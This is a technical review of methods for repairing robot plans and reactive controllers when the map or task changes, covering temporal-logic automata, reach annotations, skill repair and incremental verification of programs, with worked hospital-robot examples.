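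A bridge contains only edges of the updated graph, so each round leaves fewer deleted edges on the path and the procedure eventually stops. Guo and colleagues also state that it always finds an accepting path if one exists. Their proof shows that the repairs end but not that the search in step 4 must succeed, and that search sometimes fails even when an accepting path exists.

For example, suppose the robot is still at the store and has to reach the kitchen. Its plan leads through the ward and then through the only door to the disinfection point, but that door turns out to be locked. The search starts at the break, in ⟨ward, contaminated⟩, and finds no permitted way to the kitchen. But the robot hasn't left the store and could still take the main corridor. Running the wider search from the robot's current node instead of from the break can find this route.

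### Why a search of the map is not enough

When the trolley blocks the way out of the pharmacy, a planner that uses only the map accepts the shortcut through the ward because it reaches the kitchen. In the product automaton, a repair from ⟨pharmacy, clean⟩ must rejoin the approved path at one of its remaining nodes, ⟨kitchen, clean⟩ or ⟨dock, clean⟩. The shortcut leads to ⟨kitchen, violated⟩, so the search continues until it finds the route through the disinfection point, which reaches ⟨kitchen, clean⟩. The rest of the plan then needs no new check, by the rule in the previous section.

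The bridge can also end at the dock. If the specification contains only the hospital rule, a route that goes from the pharmacy to the dock and skips the kitchen delivery is a valid repair. To prevent this, the specification has to require a visit to the kitchen. The automaton then tracks whether the robot has made the delivery, so a robot that reaches the dock without making it is at a different node from one that has made it.

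Discarding the automaton state is also dangerous when planning from scratch. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation*, give the example of a robot that must pick up a box and drop it off at the office before picking up another. If it cannot find the drop-off point and plans again from the beginning, the new plan has it picking up another box while still carrying the first, because the new planning run has no record of the first box.

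The same idea helps a robot explore an unknown building. In *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration* (2026), the robot extends its product automaton as it discovers more of the map. If it can't complete the task within the known part, it heads for a frontier, where the known map ends. It may be able to reach the same frontier at several nodes with different automaton states, so the planner can compare how each approach affects the task.

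### Two simulated workspaces

Guo and colleagues tested their method on a patrol task in which the robot must repeatedly visit three regions and avoid all obstacles. The automaton for this task has four states. The first workspace was a grid of 36 cells, which gives a product automaton of 144 states. The robot's initial model of the grid contained no obstacles.

At its starting cell, the robot learned of two walls and six cells with obstacles. The update deleted 324 edges, and the planner needed 10 bridge searches to repair the path. The robot followed the new plan until it learned of two more walls and six more obstacles. The planner then needed 13 searches to produce a plan that was valid in the actual workspace.

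The second workspace had 12 irregularly shaped regions, which gave 48 product states. The first update, which added one wall and one obstacle, deleted 71 edges, and the planner repaired the path with two searches. Two later walls deleted 32 edges each, but none of those edges lay on the path, so the plan stayed valid and needed no repair.

All computations finished within a second on a desktop computer. The results show that a repair can take far fewer searches than there are deleted edges, but they don't show how much time it saves, because Guo and colleagues report no timing for a full search after each update. On a graph of 144 states, a full search would probably have been fast too. Later papers compared repair with full search on larger graphs.

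### When the local repair is not the cheapest

A bridge makes a plan valid again, but the result may be longer than necessary. Guo and colleagues use a depth-first search, which returns the first path it finds, though they note that a shortest-path search could replace it. Even the shortest bridge has to return to the old route, while the best new plan may follow a different one.

Suppose a patrol takes 200 seconds per lap, and a locked door forces a detour that adds 60 seconds to each lap. Another loop that satisfies the same rules takes 210 seconds per lap, but the robot needs 150 seconds to reach it. Switching saves 50 seconds per lap, so the robot makes up the travel time after three laps. A planner that only repairs the old loop can't find this alternative.

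*LTL-D* (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost new plan without restarting the search each time. It defines a plan's cost as the cost of its prefix plus β times the cost of its loop. With β = 10, the repaired patrol in the example has a cost of 2,600, and the alternative has a cost of 150 + 2,100 = 2,250.

The algorithm builds on D* Lite, an existing search method for graphs that change while a robot is moving. D* Lite works backwards from the goal and stores two estimates of the remaining cost for each node s. The first, g(s), comes from earlier searching. The second looks one step ahead:

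rhs(s) = the minimum, over all successors s′ of s, of cost(s, s′) + g(s′)

At the goal, rhs is zero. If a node's g and rhs agree, the node needs no update. When the weight of an edge changes, the algorithm recomputes rhs for the node where the edge starts. If the result differs from g, the node goes into a queue, and the algorithm passes the correction back to the node's predecessors as far as the robot's route requires. It keeps all other estimates, which remain valid as the robot moves because they measure distance to the goal, not from the start.

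Temporal-logic plans need an extra step because they have many possible goals, each with its own loop. For each accepting node, Ren and colleagues find the lowest-weight loop that returns to it. They then add an artificial goal, connect every accepting node to it with an edge that has the same weight as that node's loop, and search for the lowest-weight route from the robot to this goal. When the map changes, the algorithm updates the loops first and then the route. If the robot is already in its loop, the algorithm restarts the route search from scratch and reuses only the stored loop searches.

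Tests of the algorithm used square grids in which a robot had to visit four locations repeatedly in a fixed order. The automaton had 32 states. The product automaton ranged from 3,200 states and 20,058 transitions on a 10 × 10 grid to 320,000 states and 2,361,498 transitions on a 100 × 100 grid. The robot had the locations of the walls, but it could detect obstacles and slow patches only from a neighbouring cell, so it had to replan often.

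LTL-D* replanned about 100 times faster than a planner that reran Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path search, from the robot's current position each time. It was about ten times slower than the local repair method of Guo and colleagues, but its routes had lower costs, and this advantage grew with grid size. The cost comparison averaged only three trials per grid size. Ren and colleagues also wrote all the programs themselves in Python, so the 100-fold speedup is over a simple baseline, not an optimised planner.

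Both methods return paths in the updated product automaton, so both plans satisfy the specification. They differ in how much of the approved plan they keep. The minimum-weight plan may switch to another loop and change the arrival time at every stop, while a bridge returns to the old route after the detour, which matters if other people rely on the robot's stops. If no route satisfies the specification, LTL-D* looks for the one that violates it least. This changes the specification rather than repairing the route.

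### Moving obstacles

Chen and colleagues allow for obstacles that move. Their planner samples random points in the free space, rather than dividing the workspace into cells, and connects the points into a tree. Each node stores a position and an automaton state. While the robot moves, the planner keeps growing the tree and collects several routes that complete the task.

When an obstacle appears or moves far enough, the planner blocks all branches that cross it and switches to the best remaining stored route. If a region turns out to have different labels, the planner recomputes the automaton states throughout the tree and checks which stored routes still satisfy the task. If none does, the robot stops and waits while the planner samples more points.

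A tree contains no cycles, so it cannot represent a patrol that goes on forever. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, gives two solutions: restrict the specification to tasks that a finite path can complete, or use a sampling method that allows cycles. Chen and colleagues restrict the specification. They also leave out the "next" operator, because a robot in continuous motion has no natural next step. The hospital rule does not need that operator as long as the robot is never disinfected inside the ward.

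Their planner also passes the automaton's memory to the controller that steers the robot. The planner works out which regions would make the task impossible if the robot entered them next, and the controller avoids them like obstacles. After the hospital robot visits the ward, the controller would treat the kitchen as an obstacle until disinfection.

The guarantee is probabilistic completeness, which means that if a satisfying route exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the tree grows. This assumes that a region's true labels never change, a collision-free route to completion always exists, the robot's sensors make no errors within their range, and the robot can always brake in time. The temporal-logic formula doesn't mention collisions, so passing the formal check doesn't show that a route is collision-free.

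Chen and colleagues used simulations of a firefighting task to compare their planner with Guo and colleagues' method and with a planner that rebuilt its tree after each change. The table gives the average replanning time over 30 runs.

| Change in the workspace | Chen and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Rebuilding the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong label | 0.39 s | 0.44 s | 5.87 s |
| A moving obstacle | 1.63 s | not applicable | 6.82 s |
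| Both | 1.24 s | not applicable | 6.92 s |

When a label was wrong in an otherwise static workspace, the older method was almost as fast as the newer one, but the robot travelled 10.0 metres instead of 8.0. The newer method's main advantage is that it also handles moving obstacles.

### Teams of robots

With several robots, a repair may have to reassign tasks among them. A new task can also make a repair necessary. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming*, built a system that uses a language model to translate an operator's instructions into updates for the planner while the robots are working. In one instruction, the operator can announce a delivery in a certain room and tell the robots to avoid the bushes near its door. Avoiding the bushes affects the routes, and the delivery adds a requirement that no earlier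 check covered.

*Reactive Planning for Teams of Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhang, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2024) shows how to add a new task while disturbing the team as little as possible. The robots have different skills, and the mission is an LTL formula about which skills the team applies where. The new task is a second formula, and the team must then satisfy both.

In one example, robot 1 has to put out a fire and robot 4 has to photograph the place afterwards. A second fire breaks out, and a robot has to identify the burning object before the fire is put out. Only robot 4 can do that, so it hands its photography to robot 3, which is free, and robot 2 takes on the new fire. The algorithm finds such chains of handovers with a breadth-first search. It starts with the robots that have the skill for the new task, then checks which robots could take over their current work, and so on until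 it reaches a free robot.

When a chain ends in a free robot and causes no conflicts, this search finds one with the fewest handovers. If the team cannot do every task, the algorithm is supposed to give up those with the lowest total penalty, based on priorities the user sets. Zhang and colleagues claim that it also always finds the chain with the lowest penalty. But the algorithm considers each robot only once, in the first chain that reaches it. For example, robot 3 might be able to take over from robot 2 without a conflict, but not from robot 1. If the search reaches robot 3 through robot 1 first, it misses the better chain.

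After the handovers, the planner updates the automaton states in its existing search tree and continues searching from there. The probability of finding a plan with the lowest possible penalty approaches 1 as the tree grows, but that plan satisfies the whole mission only if its penalty is zero. In one test, three fires needed extinguishing at the same time and too few robots were available, so the planner returned a plan that left one fire burning, with a penalty of 10. Anyone who accepts repaired plans automatically therefore also has to check the penalty.

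Reassigning tasks took 0.54 to 0.64 seconds for teams of 6, 16 and 26 robots, and replanning took 0.64 to 0.84 seconds. Team size hardly affected the times because the chains were short, with search trees just over one level deep on average. Zhang and colleagues didn't time a reassignment of all tasks for comparison.

*UMBRELLA* (2026) presents a planner for teams whose tasks also change during execution and whose travel and working times are uncertain. When a robot fails, the planner reschedules the affected sub-task. Whenever something triggers replanning, the planner computes a candidate plan and adopts it only if it scores better than the current one, though even a tiny improvement is enough.

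## Repairing a controller that reacts to its environment

A repaired strategy is harder to check than a repaired route because it has to work however the environment behaves. The checker therefore checks the strategy's graph instead of running monitors over a single trace. *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Livingston, 2016) presents a way to patch such a graph locally and prove that the result is correct.

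Each node of the graph has a label that gives the truth value of every fact in the GR(1) specification. The environment controls some of these facts and the robot controls the others. At each step the environment moves first and the robot responds. A node therefore has an outgoing edge for every environment move the specification allows there, and the edge leads to the node that results from the robot's response. Two nodes can have the same label, since the robot may turn left or right in the same corridor depending on which goal it is heading for.

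Safety is the easier half of the check. The step rules in a GR(1) specification relate each state only to the next, so a strategy is safe if every edge satisfies them. Edges outside the repair don't need to be re-checked unless their rules have changed. A rule that depends on the past, such as the hospital's ban on entering the kitchen after the ward, needs an extra variable *contaminated* in the labels, which serves the same purpose as the monitor's state.

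Goals are harder, because a repair can be safe at every step and still never reach one. Suppose a robot must keep visiting the pharmacy and the store, and its route to the pharmacy goes through the hall, the corridor, the lobby and a landing. Then the door between the corridor and the lobby stops opening from the corridor side. A repair that sends the robot from the corridor back to the hall breaks no step rule. But the old strategy sends the robot from the hall to the corridor, so it goes back and forth between the two forever. The fault is in the cycle that the old and new edges form together, not in any single edge.

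### Which changes affect a strategy

Livingston's basic method handles changes to the moves available to the robot or the environment, while the goals and the assumptions about recurring events stay the same. Such a change makes a repair necessary at a node in two cases:

- The environment can now make a move there that it could not make before, so the strategy has no answer to it.
- The robot's answer to one of the environment's moves is no longer safe.

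Other changes to the moves leave the strategy correct. If the environment loses a move, the strategy contains a response that the robot will never need. If the robot gains a move, its old responses are still safe, though it may miss a shorter route. Guo and colleagues showed that a newly possible move never invalidates a plan for a route, but for strategies this holds only if the new move belongs to the robot.

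As with routes, news about a room that the robot never enters requires no repair.

A new environment move may become known only when the environment makes it. The strategy then has no node for the robot's situation, and the original guarantee no longer applies because it depended on the assumption that this move was impossible. Livingston therefore includes the robot's current state among the starting points of the patch.

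### A certificate for strategies

To rule out cycles that never reach a goal, Livingston attaches a pair (i, r) to every node and calls these pairs a reach annotation. The index i identifies the goal that the strategy is pursuing, and r is a whole number that measures progress towards it. The pairs have to meet four conditions:

- The number r is 0 exactly at the nodes where goal i holds.
- At any other node, the strategy keeps pursuing goal i at the next step, and r does not rise.
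- If r stays at the same positive value along a stretch of nodes, one of the recurring assumptions about the environment is false at all of them.
- When r is 0, the strategy moves on to a later goal in a fixed cyclic order, and any goal that it skips must also hold at that node.

The condition on stretches with constant r lets the robot wait. For example, if the specification assumes that a side room is free again and again, the robot may stand outside without making progress while the room is occupied.

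Livingston proves that a strategy with a reach annotation satisfies its specification. If r returns to 0 infinitely often during an infinite execution, the strategy keeps working through the goals in order and reaches each of them infinitely often. If r stops returning to 0, then from some point on it never rises. Since r is a whole number and can't fall forever without reaching 0, it eventually stays at a positive value, and one recurring assumption is false from then on. The specification requires the guarantees only if the assumptions hold, so the execution satisfies it in this case too.

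The annotation is therefore a certificate that a checker can confirm by going through the nodes and edges of the strategy, without solving a game. In the hospital example, on the way to the pharmacy, the hall has the number 4 and the corridor has 3. The bad repair adds an edge from the corridor to the hall, and the checker rejects it because r rises along that edge.

Synthesis can produce the numbers as a by-product, because it works backwards from each goal. Its basic operation takes a set of states X and computes

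Pre(X) = the states in which, for every move the environment may make, the robot has a safe answer that leads into X.

The synthesis program starts from the states where the goal holds and repeatedly adds such predecessors, together with states where the robot can wait while an assumption is false. This gives a growing sequence of sets, and r records how early a state joins. Livingston notes that storing these numbers doesn't change how the running time of synthesis grows with problem size.

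He also claims that any correct strategy, whatever its origin, can be annotated in time proportional to its size times the number of goals. His construction makes one copy of the strategy for each goal and sets r to 0 where that goal holds and 1 elsewhere. This fails when the robot needs several steps to reach a goal while all assumptions hold, because r then stays at 1 without justification.

The claim holds under a different numbering. Within each copy, nodes that can all reach one another without passing through the goal form a group, and groups closer to the goal get lower numbers. If a group with a cycle contained, for every assumption, some node where that assumption holds, the environment could keep the robot circling through all those nodes. It would then meet every assumption while the robot never reached its goal. A correct strategy rules this out, so every group with a cycle has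 an assumption that is false at all of its nodes.

### The patch, step by step

When a change affects some nodes between goals, Livingston's algorithm repairs the strategy separately for each goal i that it was pursuing at those nodes:

1. Choose a neighbourhood, a set of states that includes the states of all the affected nodes. For a robot, it can be everything within a certain distance of the blocked spot.
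2. Collect the strategy's nodes for goal i whose states lie in the neighbourhood.
3. Form the entry set from the states at which the robot can enter these nodes from outside. Add its current state if it is already inside.
4. Let m be the smallest number r among the affected nodes and the entry nodes. Form the exit set from the states of collected nodes that have numbers below m and an edge leading out of the neighbourhood.
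5. Solve a local game under the new rules. Its solution must lead from every entry state to some exit state whatever the environment does, unless a recurring assumption fails for good.
6. Replace the old nodes in the neighbourhood with the local solution, and connect its exits to the old strategy.
7. Rescale the numbers so that they again never rise on the way to the goal.

Requiring exits to have numbers below m prevents the robot from going back and forth between the hall and the corridor, because it always leaves the patch closer to the goal, by the old strategy's measure, than it was when it entered.

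The local game is also easier to solve than the original. Full GR(1) synthesis has to make sure the robot can go on from each goal to the next forever, which requires an outer loop that repeats until the set of winning states stops shrinking. The local game ends at the exit, so it doesn't need that loop.

For the rescaling, let k be the largest number at an exit and ℓ the largest number in the local solution. The algorithm picks the smallest positive whole number α for which

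α(m − k) > ℓ.

The repair method multiplies the old numbers for goal i by α. The numbers in the local solution then need an offset of αk, which makes them at most αk + ℓ. Any old node that leads into the local solution while pursuing the same goal has a number of at least αm, which is larger.

### A worked example

In the hospital, the robot can avoid the faulty door by going through a side room that connects the corridor to the lobby. Nurses use this room, and the robot may enter only when it is free. The specification assumes that the room is free infinitely often and that nobody enters while the robot is inside. The table shows the nodes on the way to the pharmacy. The old strategy does not take the side room into account, so each of its rows represents two nodes, one with the room free and one with it occupied.

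| Node | Situation | Old number | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | corridor | 3 | removed |
| 6 | corridor, side room free | | 11 |
| 7 | corridor, side room occupied | | 10 |
| 8 | side room | | 9 |
| 3 | lobby | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | landing | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | pharmacy | 0 | 0 |

Only node 2 is affected, because its move to the lobby is no longer possible. The neighbourhood consists of the corridor, the side room and the lobby, so it contains nodes 2 and 3 of the old strategy. The robot enters at node 2, which gives m = 3. Node 3 has the number 2 and leads out to the landing, so the lobby is the exit and k = 2.

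In the local solution, the robot waits in the corridor until the side room is free, then goes through it to the lobby. The local numbers are 3 for node 6, 2 for node 7, 1 for the side room and 0 for the lobby, so ℓ = 3. The smallest α with α(3 − 2) > 3 is 4. The repair therefore multiplies the old numbers by 4 and adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the local ones.

The number now falls at every step from the hall to the pharmacy, except while the robot waits at node 7. It stays at 10 during the wait, which the annotation allows because the side room is occupied, contrary to the assumption that it is free. If a nurse occupies the room forever, the robot never reaches the pharmacy, but the environment has then violated its assumption.

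Livingston proves that the patched strategy satisfies the changed specification and has a valid annotation, so the next change can start from it. However, his algorithm as written contains two slips, one of which is that it adds an offset to the local numbers without multiplying it by α. With an offset of 2, the lobby in the example would get 2 and the landing after it would get 4, so the annotation would be invalid even though the strategy is correct.

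The algorithm also deletes all the old nodes for goal i in the neighbourhood. An exit node may have a second edge, for a different environment move, that stays inside the neighbourhood. Deleting the node at the end of that edge leaves the controller with no response to that move. The old nodes that the exits still lead to can safely stay because their numbers are below m, so the change doesn't affect them.

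Checking every node and edge of the finished strategy after a patch, including the annotation, would catch both errors. This check is worth doing instead of relying on the proof that the patching method is correct, and it takes far less work than solving the game again.

### When the local game has no solution

A local game can fail even when the task is still possible. If the neighbourhood in the example had left out the side room, the local game would have had no solution, even though the detour exists. A larger neighbourhood solves this problem.

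The local game is also stricter than the task. It requires a way out from every entry state, though a new strategy might avoid some of those states altogether. For instance, the hall may have a second door that leads to the pharmacy without passing through the corridor. The game also has to end at a state the old strategy used, but the best new route to the goal may never rejoin the old one.

When enlarging the neighbourhood doesn't help, the remaining test is full synthesis from the robot's current state. If that fails, no strategy satisfies the specification in the model. Livingston warns that trying several neighbourhoods first can take longer in total than running full synthesis from the start.

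### Changes to the goals

A patch between goals requires that the change not affect the goal nodes. If a trolley blocks part of a goal region, the patch has to lead through the goal. Livingston then solves a series of local games in reverse order. He first finds the states at the last affected goal from which the robot can reach the exit, then the states at the previous goal from which it can reach those, and so on back to the entry. If the neighbourhood covers the passage from every goal to the next, the algorithm runs full synthesis instead of patching. Livingston omits the proof for this version because it resembles the others.

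His method also handles added or removed goals. To add a goal, the algorithm picks an existing goal close to the new one, then solves one local game from that goal to the new one and another from the new one to the next goal in the order. The patched strategy still satisfies the old specification, since the robot still visits all the old goals. Because no finite trace violates a liveness requirement, the robot can keep following its old strategy while the algorithm computes the patch.

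Livingston proves that this procedure can fail even though a suitable strategy existed at the start. Suppose a hall has one-way doors to an east wing and a west wing, each with a linen cupboard, and the robot has to keep visiting a cupboard. The strategy takes the robot east. Then somebody adds a room in the west wing as a second goal. A strategy that went west from the hall would have met both goals, but the robot can't get back from the east wing, so no algorithm can now find a strategy that meets both.

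Removing a goal is simpler. The old strategy remains correct because it still visits everything the new specification requires. Patching only removes the unnecessary steps. This requires solving one local game, which always has a solution because the old strategy already provides one.

### Livingston's experiments

Livingston compared patching with full synthesis on random 32 × 32 grids, with fixed obstacles filling 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells. The robot had to keep visiting five goal cells while avoiding two moving obstacles. Each moving obstacle stayed within a 3 × 3 block, and the specification included the assumption that it would always return to the centre.

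After computing a strategy, he blocked one more cell that the strategy could visit, other than a goal or the starting cell. The patching program tried neighbourhoods of increasing radius, from one cell to five, until it found a patch. He ran 139 trials on these grids and another 370 on random networks of 200 points. In the networks, the environment could temporarily close between 10 and 50 points, and he permanently removed one point.

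Livingston plots patching time as a fraction of full synthesis time, without giving exact averages. The scale runs from 0 to 1, so patching was faster on average in every setting. He doesn't report how often patching failed at every radius. The design also favours patching, because each trial changed only one cell or point and always left the goals free.

To test added goals, he started with one goal on each grid and added nine more, one at a time. He ran 43 trials on grids and 300 on random networks, and the plots again show that patching took less time on average than full synthesis.

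Patching is fast, but it can make the robot less efficient over a long mission. The method doesn't consider how long the resulting journeys are, and it doesn't mark patches as temporary. If a technician fixes the door to the lobby, the robot gains a move, but the new move affects no node, so the robot keeps taking the detour through the side room. Livingston expects such detours to accumulate and leaves their removal to future work.

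### Changing what the robot can do

Sometimes full synthesis fails because no strategy can satisfy the specification with the moves the robot has. One option is to weaken the assumptions or guarantees, which a later section covers. Another is to keep the task and change the robot's abilities.

In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) take the second approach. They build strategies from skills, which are ready-made controllers for single movements, such as carrying a cup across a table. Like an action in a plan, each skill has a precondition. It also has a postcondition, which is the set of states in which it can end.

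In these GR(1) specifications, the effects of a skill are assumptions about the environment. When the robot runs a skill in a given state, the specification assumes that the next state will be one of the listed outcomes, and if there are several, the environment chooses among them. If the skill leads to a state that isn't listed, the assumption fails, and the proof that the strategy is correct doesn't cover what happens next.

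The description also lists the states that the robot passes through while a skill is running. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit find these by running the skill several times and recording the results. Their simplest example shows why the intermediate states matter. A robot moves on a board of nine squares, and it must keep visiting the lower left and upper right corners without ever entering the lower right one. Writing each square as (column, row), counted from (0,0) at the lower left, its skill for the outward journey follows the path

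(0,0) → (1,0) → (2,0) → (2,1) → (2,2).

A check of only the skill's start and end squares would miss that its path goes through the forbidden corner (2,0), because both of those squares are allowed. When the specification includes the intermediate squares, synthesis shows that the task is impossible.

The repair program then changes the skill in small steps. In one run of the example, it first adds the moves from (1,0) to (1,1) and from (1,1) to (2,1). Synthesis fails again, because the skill can now go from (1,0) to either (1,1) or (2,0), and synthesis assumes that the environment will choose the worse outcome. The program then removes the move to (2,0), which leaves the path

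(0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1) → (2,1) → (2,2).

Synthesis now succeeds. The repair program chooses at random among the permitted changes, which does not invalidate the symbolic proof because synthesis runs again on the whole task after each change. The program cannot change the task or the user's own assumptions, and the user can also restrict which facts about the world a repair may alter.

### From a symbolic repair to a real movement

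A path through squares on a board still has to become a movement the robot can perform. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit train a small neural network to generate a new trajectory from the original one. In training, they weight the temporal-logic constraint 50 times as heavily as staying close to the original trajectory.

The result then passes only if at least 90% of sampled trajectories follow the new path and the robot has a controller that can carry them out. If a trajectory fails, the program identifies the steps that went wrong, forbids them in future suggestions and returns to the symbolic repair.

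On the board, the program rejected two suggestions in this way before finding one that worked. In eight simulated demonstrations, it found workable repairs that changed preconditions, postconditions or intermediate states, sometimes for two skills at once. These demonstrations show the range of possible repairs but don't measure a success rate.

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit also used a real two-armed robot, a Baxter, which had to keep moving a block across a table while avoiding a phone in the middle. One suggestion was to carry the block behind the phone. The block had a valid path, but the robot's arm would have collided with the robot itself. The program then found a movement that passed in front of the phone, and the robot carried it out.

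All repairs happen offline, before the robot resumes the task. The method recomputes the whole strategy after every change to a skill, so, unlike Livingston's patches, it saves no verification work. But it can solve tasks for which no patch exists.

The check of the physical movement is much weaker than the check of the strategy. Synthesis assumes that a skill always produces one of its listed outcomes, but the sampling test accepts a skill that does so in only 90% of trials. If each run independently had a 90% chance of producing a listed outcome, ten runs in a row would all do so only about 35% of the time. A task that repeats forever would almost certainly include deviations. Many would be harmless, but the formal guarantee covers none of them.

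A skill repair also adds a movement that the approver of the original controller never saw. The Baxter's specification protects the phone but would not protect a cup of coffee at the front of the table, where the block now travels. Livingston's patches use only moves already in the current model, but they can combine those moves in ways the approver didn't expect, such as sending the robot through a side room that nurses use.

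## Reusing earlier proofs after a program or model changes

Livingston's reach annotation lets a checker confirm a patched strategy without solving the game again, because synthesis left the necessary data behind. Engineers can do something similar with programs. A robot's plan may be a program with conditions, loops and calls to other programs, and verifying it can take minutes or hours. After a small edit, there are several ways to reuse the earlier proof:

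- *Dependency tracing* works out which earlier results the change could affect and recomputes only those.
- *Caching* stores the result of each computation together with its inputs, and looks the result up when the same inputs come up again.
- *Contracts* record what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees to them. After a change to one component, the checker compares that component only with its own contract.
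- *Certificate replay* keeps the data behind the earlier proof, such as the list of cases it distinguished, and tests whether the same data proves the new version correct.

Dependency tracing and caching reuse old results without testing them, so a missed dependency can lead to a faulty program being accepted, as with the hospital's last dose of disinfection fluid. Certificate replay avoids this risk because it tests the old data against the new version.

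### From the edit to the root of the syntax tree

Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification*, present SiDECAR, a framework that traces dependencies through a program's syntax tree. The root of this tree stands for the whole program, and each node below it stands for a smaller part, down to single words. SiDECAR attaches a result to every node and computes it only from the results of the node's children. After an edit, it proceeds as follows:

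1. Parse the text around the edit again and build a new subtree.
2. Put the new subtree in the place of the old one.
3. Compute the result for the top node of the new subtree.
4. If this result is the same as before, stop, because nothing else in the tree can change.
5. Otherwise, recompute the results of the nodes on the path from there to the root.

All other nodes keep their results. The path's length normally grows with the logarithm of the program's length, so doubling the program's length adds about one node to the path.

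In one example, a program calls an operation A, sets a variable x to true, and then calls operation B if x is true and A otherwise. The safety constraint is that calls to A and B alternate, starting with A. The monitor for this constraint has three states, *A next*, *B next* and *violated*. The result for each part of the program gives the monitor's final state for every state it might be in when that part starts.

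| Part of the program | From *A next* | From *B next* |
|---|---|---|
| call A | B next | violated |
| if x then call B, else call A | violated if x is true, otherwise B next | A next if x is true, otherwise violated |
| set x to true, then the "if" | violated | A next |
| whole program | A next | violated |
| **After the edit:** set x to false, then the "if" | B next | violated |
| **After the edit:** whole program | violated | violated |

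The original program starts in *A next* and satisfies the constraint. Changing "true" to "false" makes it call A twice in a row. SiDECAR finds the violation by reusing the stored results for the first call and the "if" statement, and it processes 7 entries instead of the 26 in the original analysis.

SiDECAR stores results for every possible starting state, whereas the check of a fixed plan follows a single monitor state. Storing all these results takes more work at first, but SiDECAR can then combine the results for whole blocks of unchanged code without rechecking them.

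An edit can change parts of the syntax tree beyond the edited text. In the expression 5\*4+2+6\*7\*8, replacing 6\*7\*8 with 7\*8 leaves the rest of the tree alone, but replacing the second plus sign with a multiplication sign changes how the numbers group. The example analysis also follows each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a violation that appears later.

### Reusing a graph of program states

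Many model checkers explore a graph of the states that a program can reach, and they can trace dependencies in that graph instead. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods. Regression model checking saves the graph from the previous version. When the program changes, it uses an impact analysis to mark the parts of the graph whose behaviour could differ, and skips the rest. A related method, extreme model checking, follows the old proof through the new program until the proof no longer fits, then restarts the search from there. Depending on where the change is, that search may still cover much of the graph.

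The effect of a change also depends on whether it adds or removes transitions. Guo and colleagues showed that only removed moves can invalidate a plan consisting of a single route. When every possible execution of a program must satisfy the specification, adding a transition can cause a violation, but removing one can't as long as every state still has a successor, because removal leaves fewer executions.

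For a safety constraint, the checker follows the new transition and explores only the combinations of program state and monitor state that it has not visited. Liveness requirements need a wider search because a new transition can connect old states in a cycle that never reaches the goal, such as the robot's endless trips between the hall and the corridor.

### Measured savings on C programs

Bianculli and colleagues (2026) apply SiDECAR to programs in KernelC, a subset of C. Programmers can annotate each function with a precondition and a postcondition, and each loop with an invariant, a statement that remains true after every iteration. In their experiments, the researchers changed one place in each program and compared incremental verification with verification from scratch.

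| Program | Lines | From scratch | Incremental | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single short functions | 6–10 | 61 ms | 52 ms | 1.2 |
| Seven independent functions | 54 | 1,127 ms | 49 ms | 23 |
| The same seven, with a new function that calls them all | 60 | 1,188 ms | 221 ms | 5.4 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 180 | 14.1 s | 11.1 s | 1.3 |
| Search tree, one loop replaced by recursion | 434–450 | 2,249 s | 90 s | 25 |
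| Search tree, two rotation functions merged | 434–450 | 2,416 s | 1,612 s | 1.5 |

The first four rows are averages over many edits, most of which changed a single operator or value, and the speedup varied widely between edits. Reuse saves a lot of time only if the edit doesn't affect the part of the proof that takes longest to check. With seven independent functions, verification was 141 times faster when the edit was in the simplest function, but only 1.4 times faster when it was in the function that took most of the verification time.

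For 7 of the 41 edits to the collision-avoidance program, the incremental run saved 2% of the time or less. In one case it took 28.91 seconds instead of 28.98. The incremental run was more than five times as fast for three edits, but all three introduced errors that even the full check found in about a second.

These results were poor mainly because the collision-avoidance and search-tree programs had no preconditions, postconditions or invariants, only a few assertions. The verifier therefore had to follow each program from beginning to end, and an early difference could affect everything after it. The search tree's rotation functions caused a similar problem, because the program calls them often and the verifier had to go through the new version at every call.

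Preparing for reuse did not make the first check much slower. On 29 annotated programs, the prototype took 8.6 seconds in total, while MatchC, an existing tool without incremental checking, took 12.3 seconds. The prototype was slower than MatchC on a few programs with difficult constraints.

### Checking a component against its contract

An example in the same paper shows how changing one function can force the verifier to re-check another when there is no contract. In a program that sorts a list, a function for finding the smallest element calls *swap*, which crashes on a list with one element. The repair adds a single condition to *swap*. Because *swap* has no precondition or postcondition, the verifier has to check the calling function again, including the new code in *swap*. With a contract, it could check *swap* alone.

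Contracts also reduce the number of states a checker has to explore. *Handling State Space Explosion in Component-Based Systems* (Nejati, Abd. Ghani and colleagues, 2017) explains that a system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, so five components with 100 states each can have ten billion. If only one component changes, checking it against a simple contract may involve little more than its own 100 states.

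Suppose the hospital robot has a component for ward deliveries, which both its day schedule and its evening round use. The component has this contract:

- It assumes that the robot starts clean and that the disinfection point has at least one dose of fluid.
- It guarantees that the robot never enters the kitchen while contaminated, that it is clean at the end, and that the delivery uses at most one dose.

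The disinfection point starts the day with three doses. The day schedule makes two ward deliveries and the evening round makes one, each followed by a kitchen visit. A checker can prove from the contract alone that at least one dose remains before each delivery and that the robot is clean whenever it enters the kitchen.

Now a bed blocks the aisle in the ward, and a repair sends the robot around the other side. The checker runs the monitor over the new delivery route and counts the doses. The robot still stops at the disinfection point before it leaves and uses one dose, so the component meets its contract. The day schedule and the evening round therefore need no new check, however long they are.

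Later, the hospital installs a new spray nozzle that uses two doses each time. The component can no longer guarantee that one dose is enough and must now assume that two are available. The schedule and the evening round both relied on the old numbers, so the checker has to verify both again. It finds that the first delivery leaves only one dose, which is too few for the second. The contract saves no work here, even though the change to the component is small.

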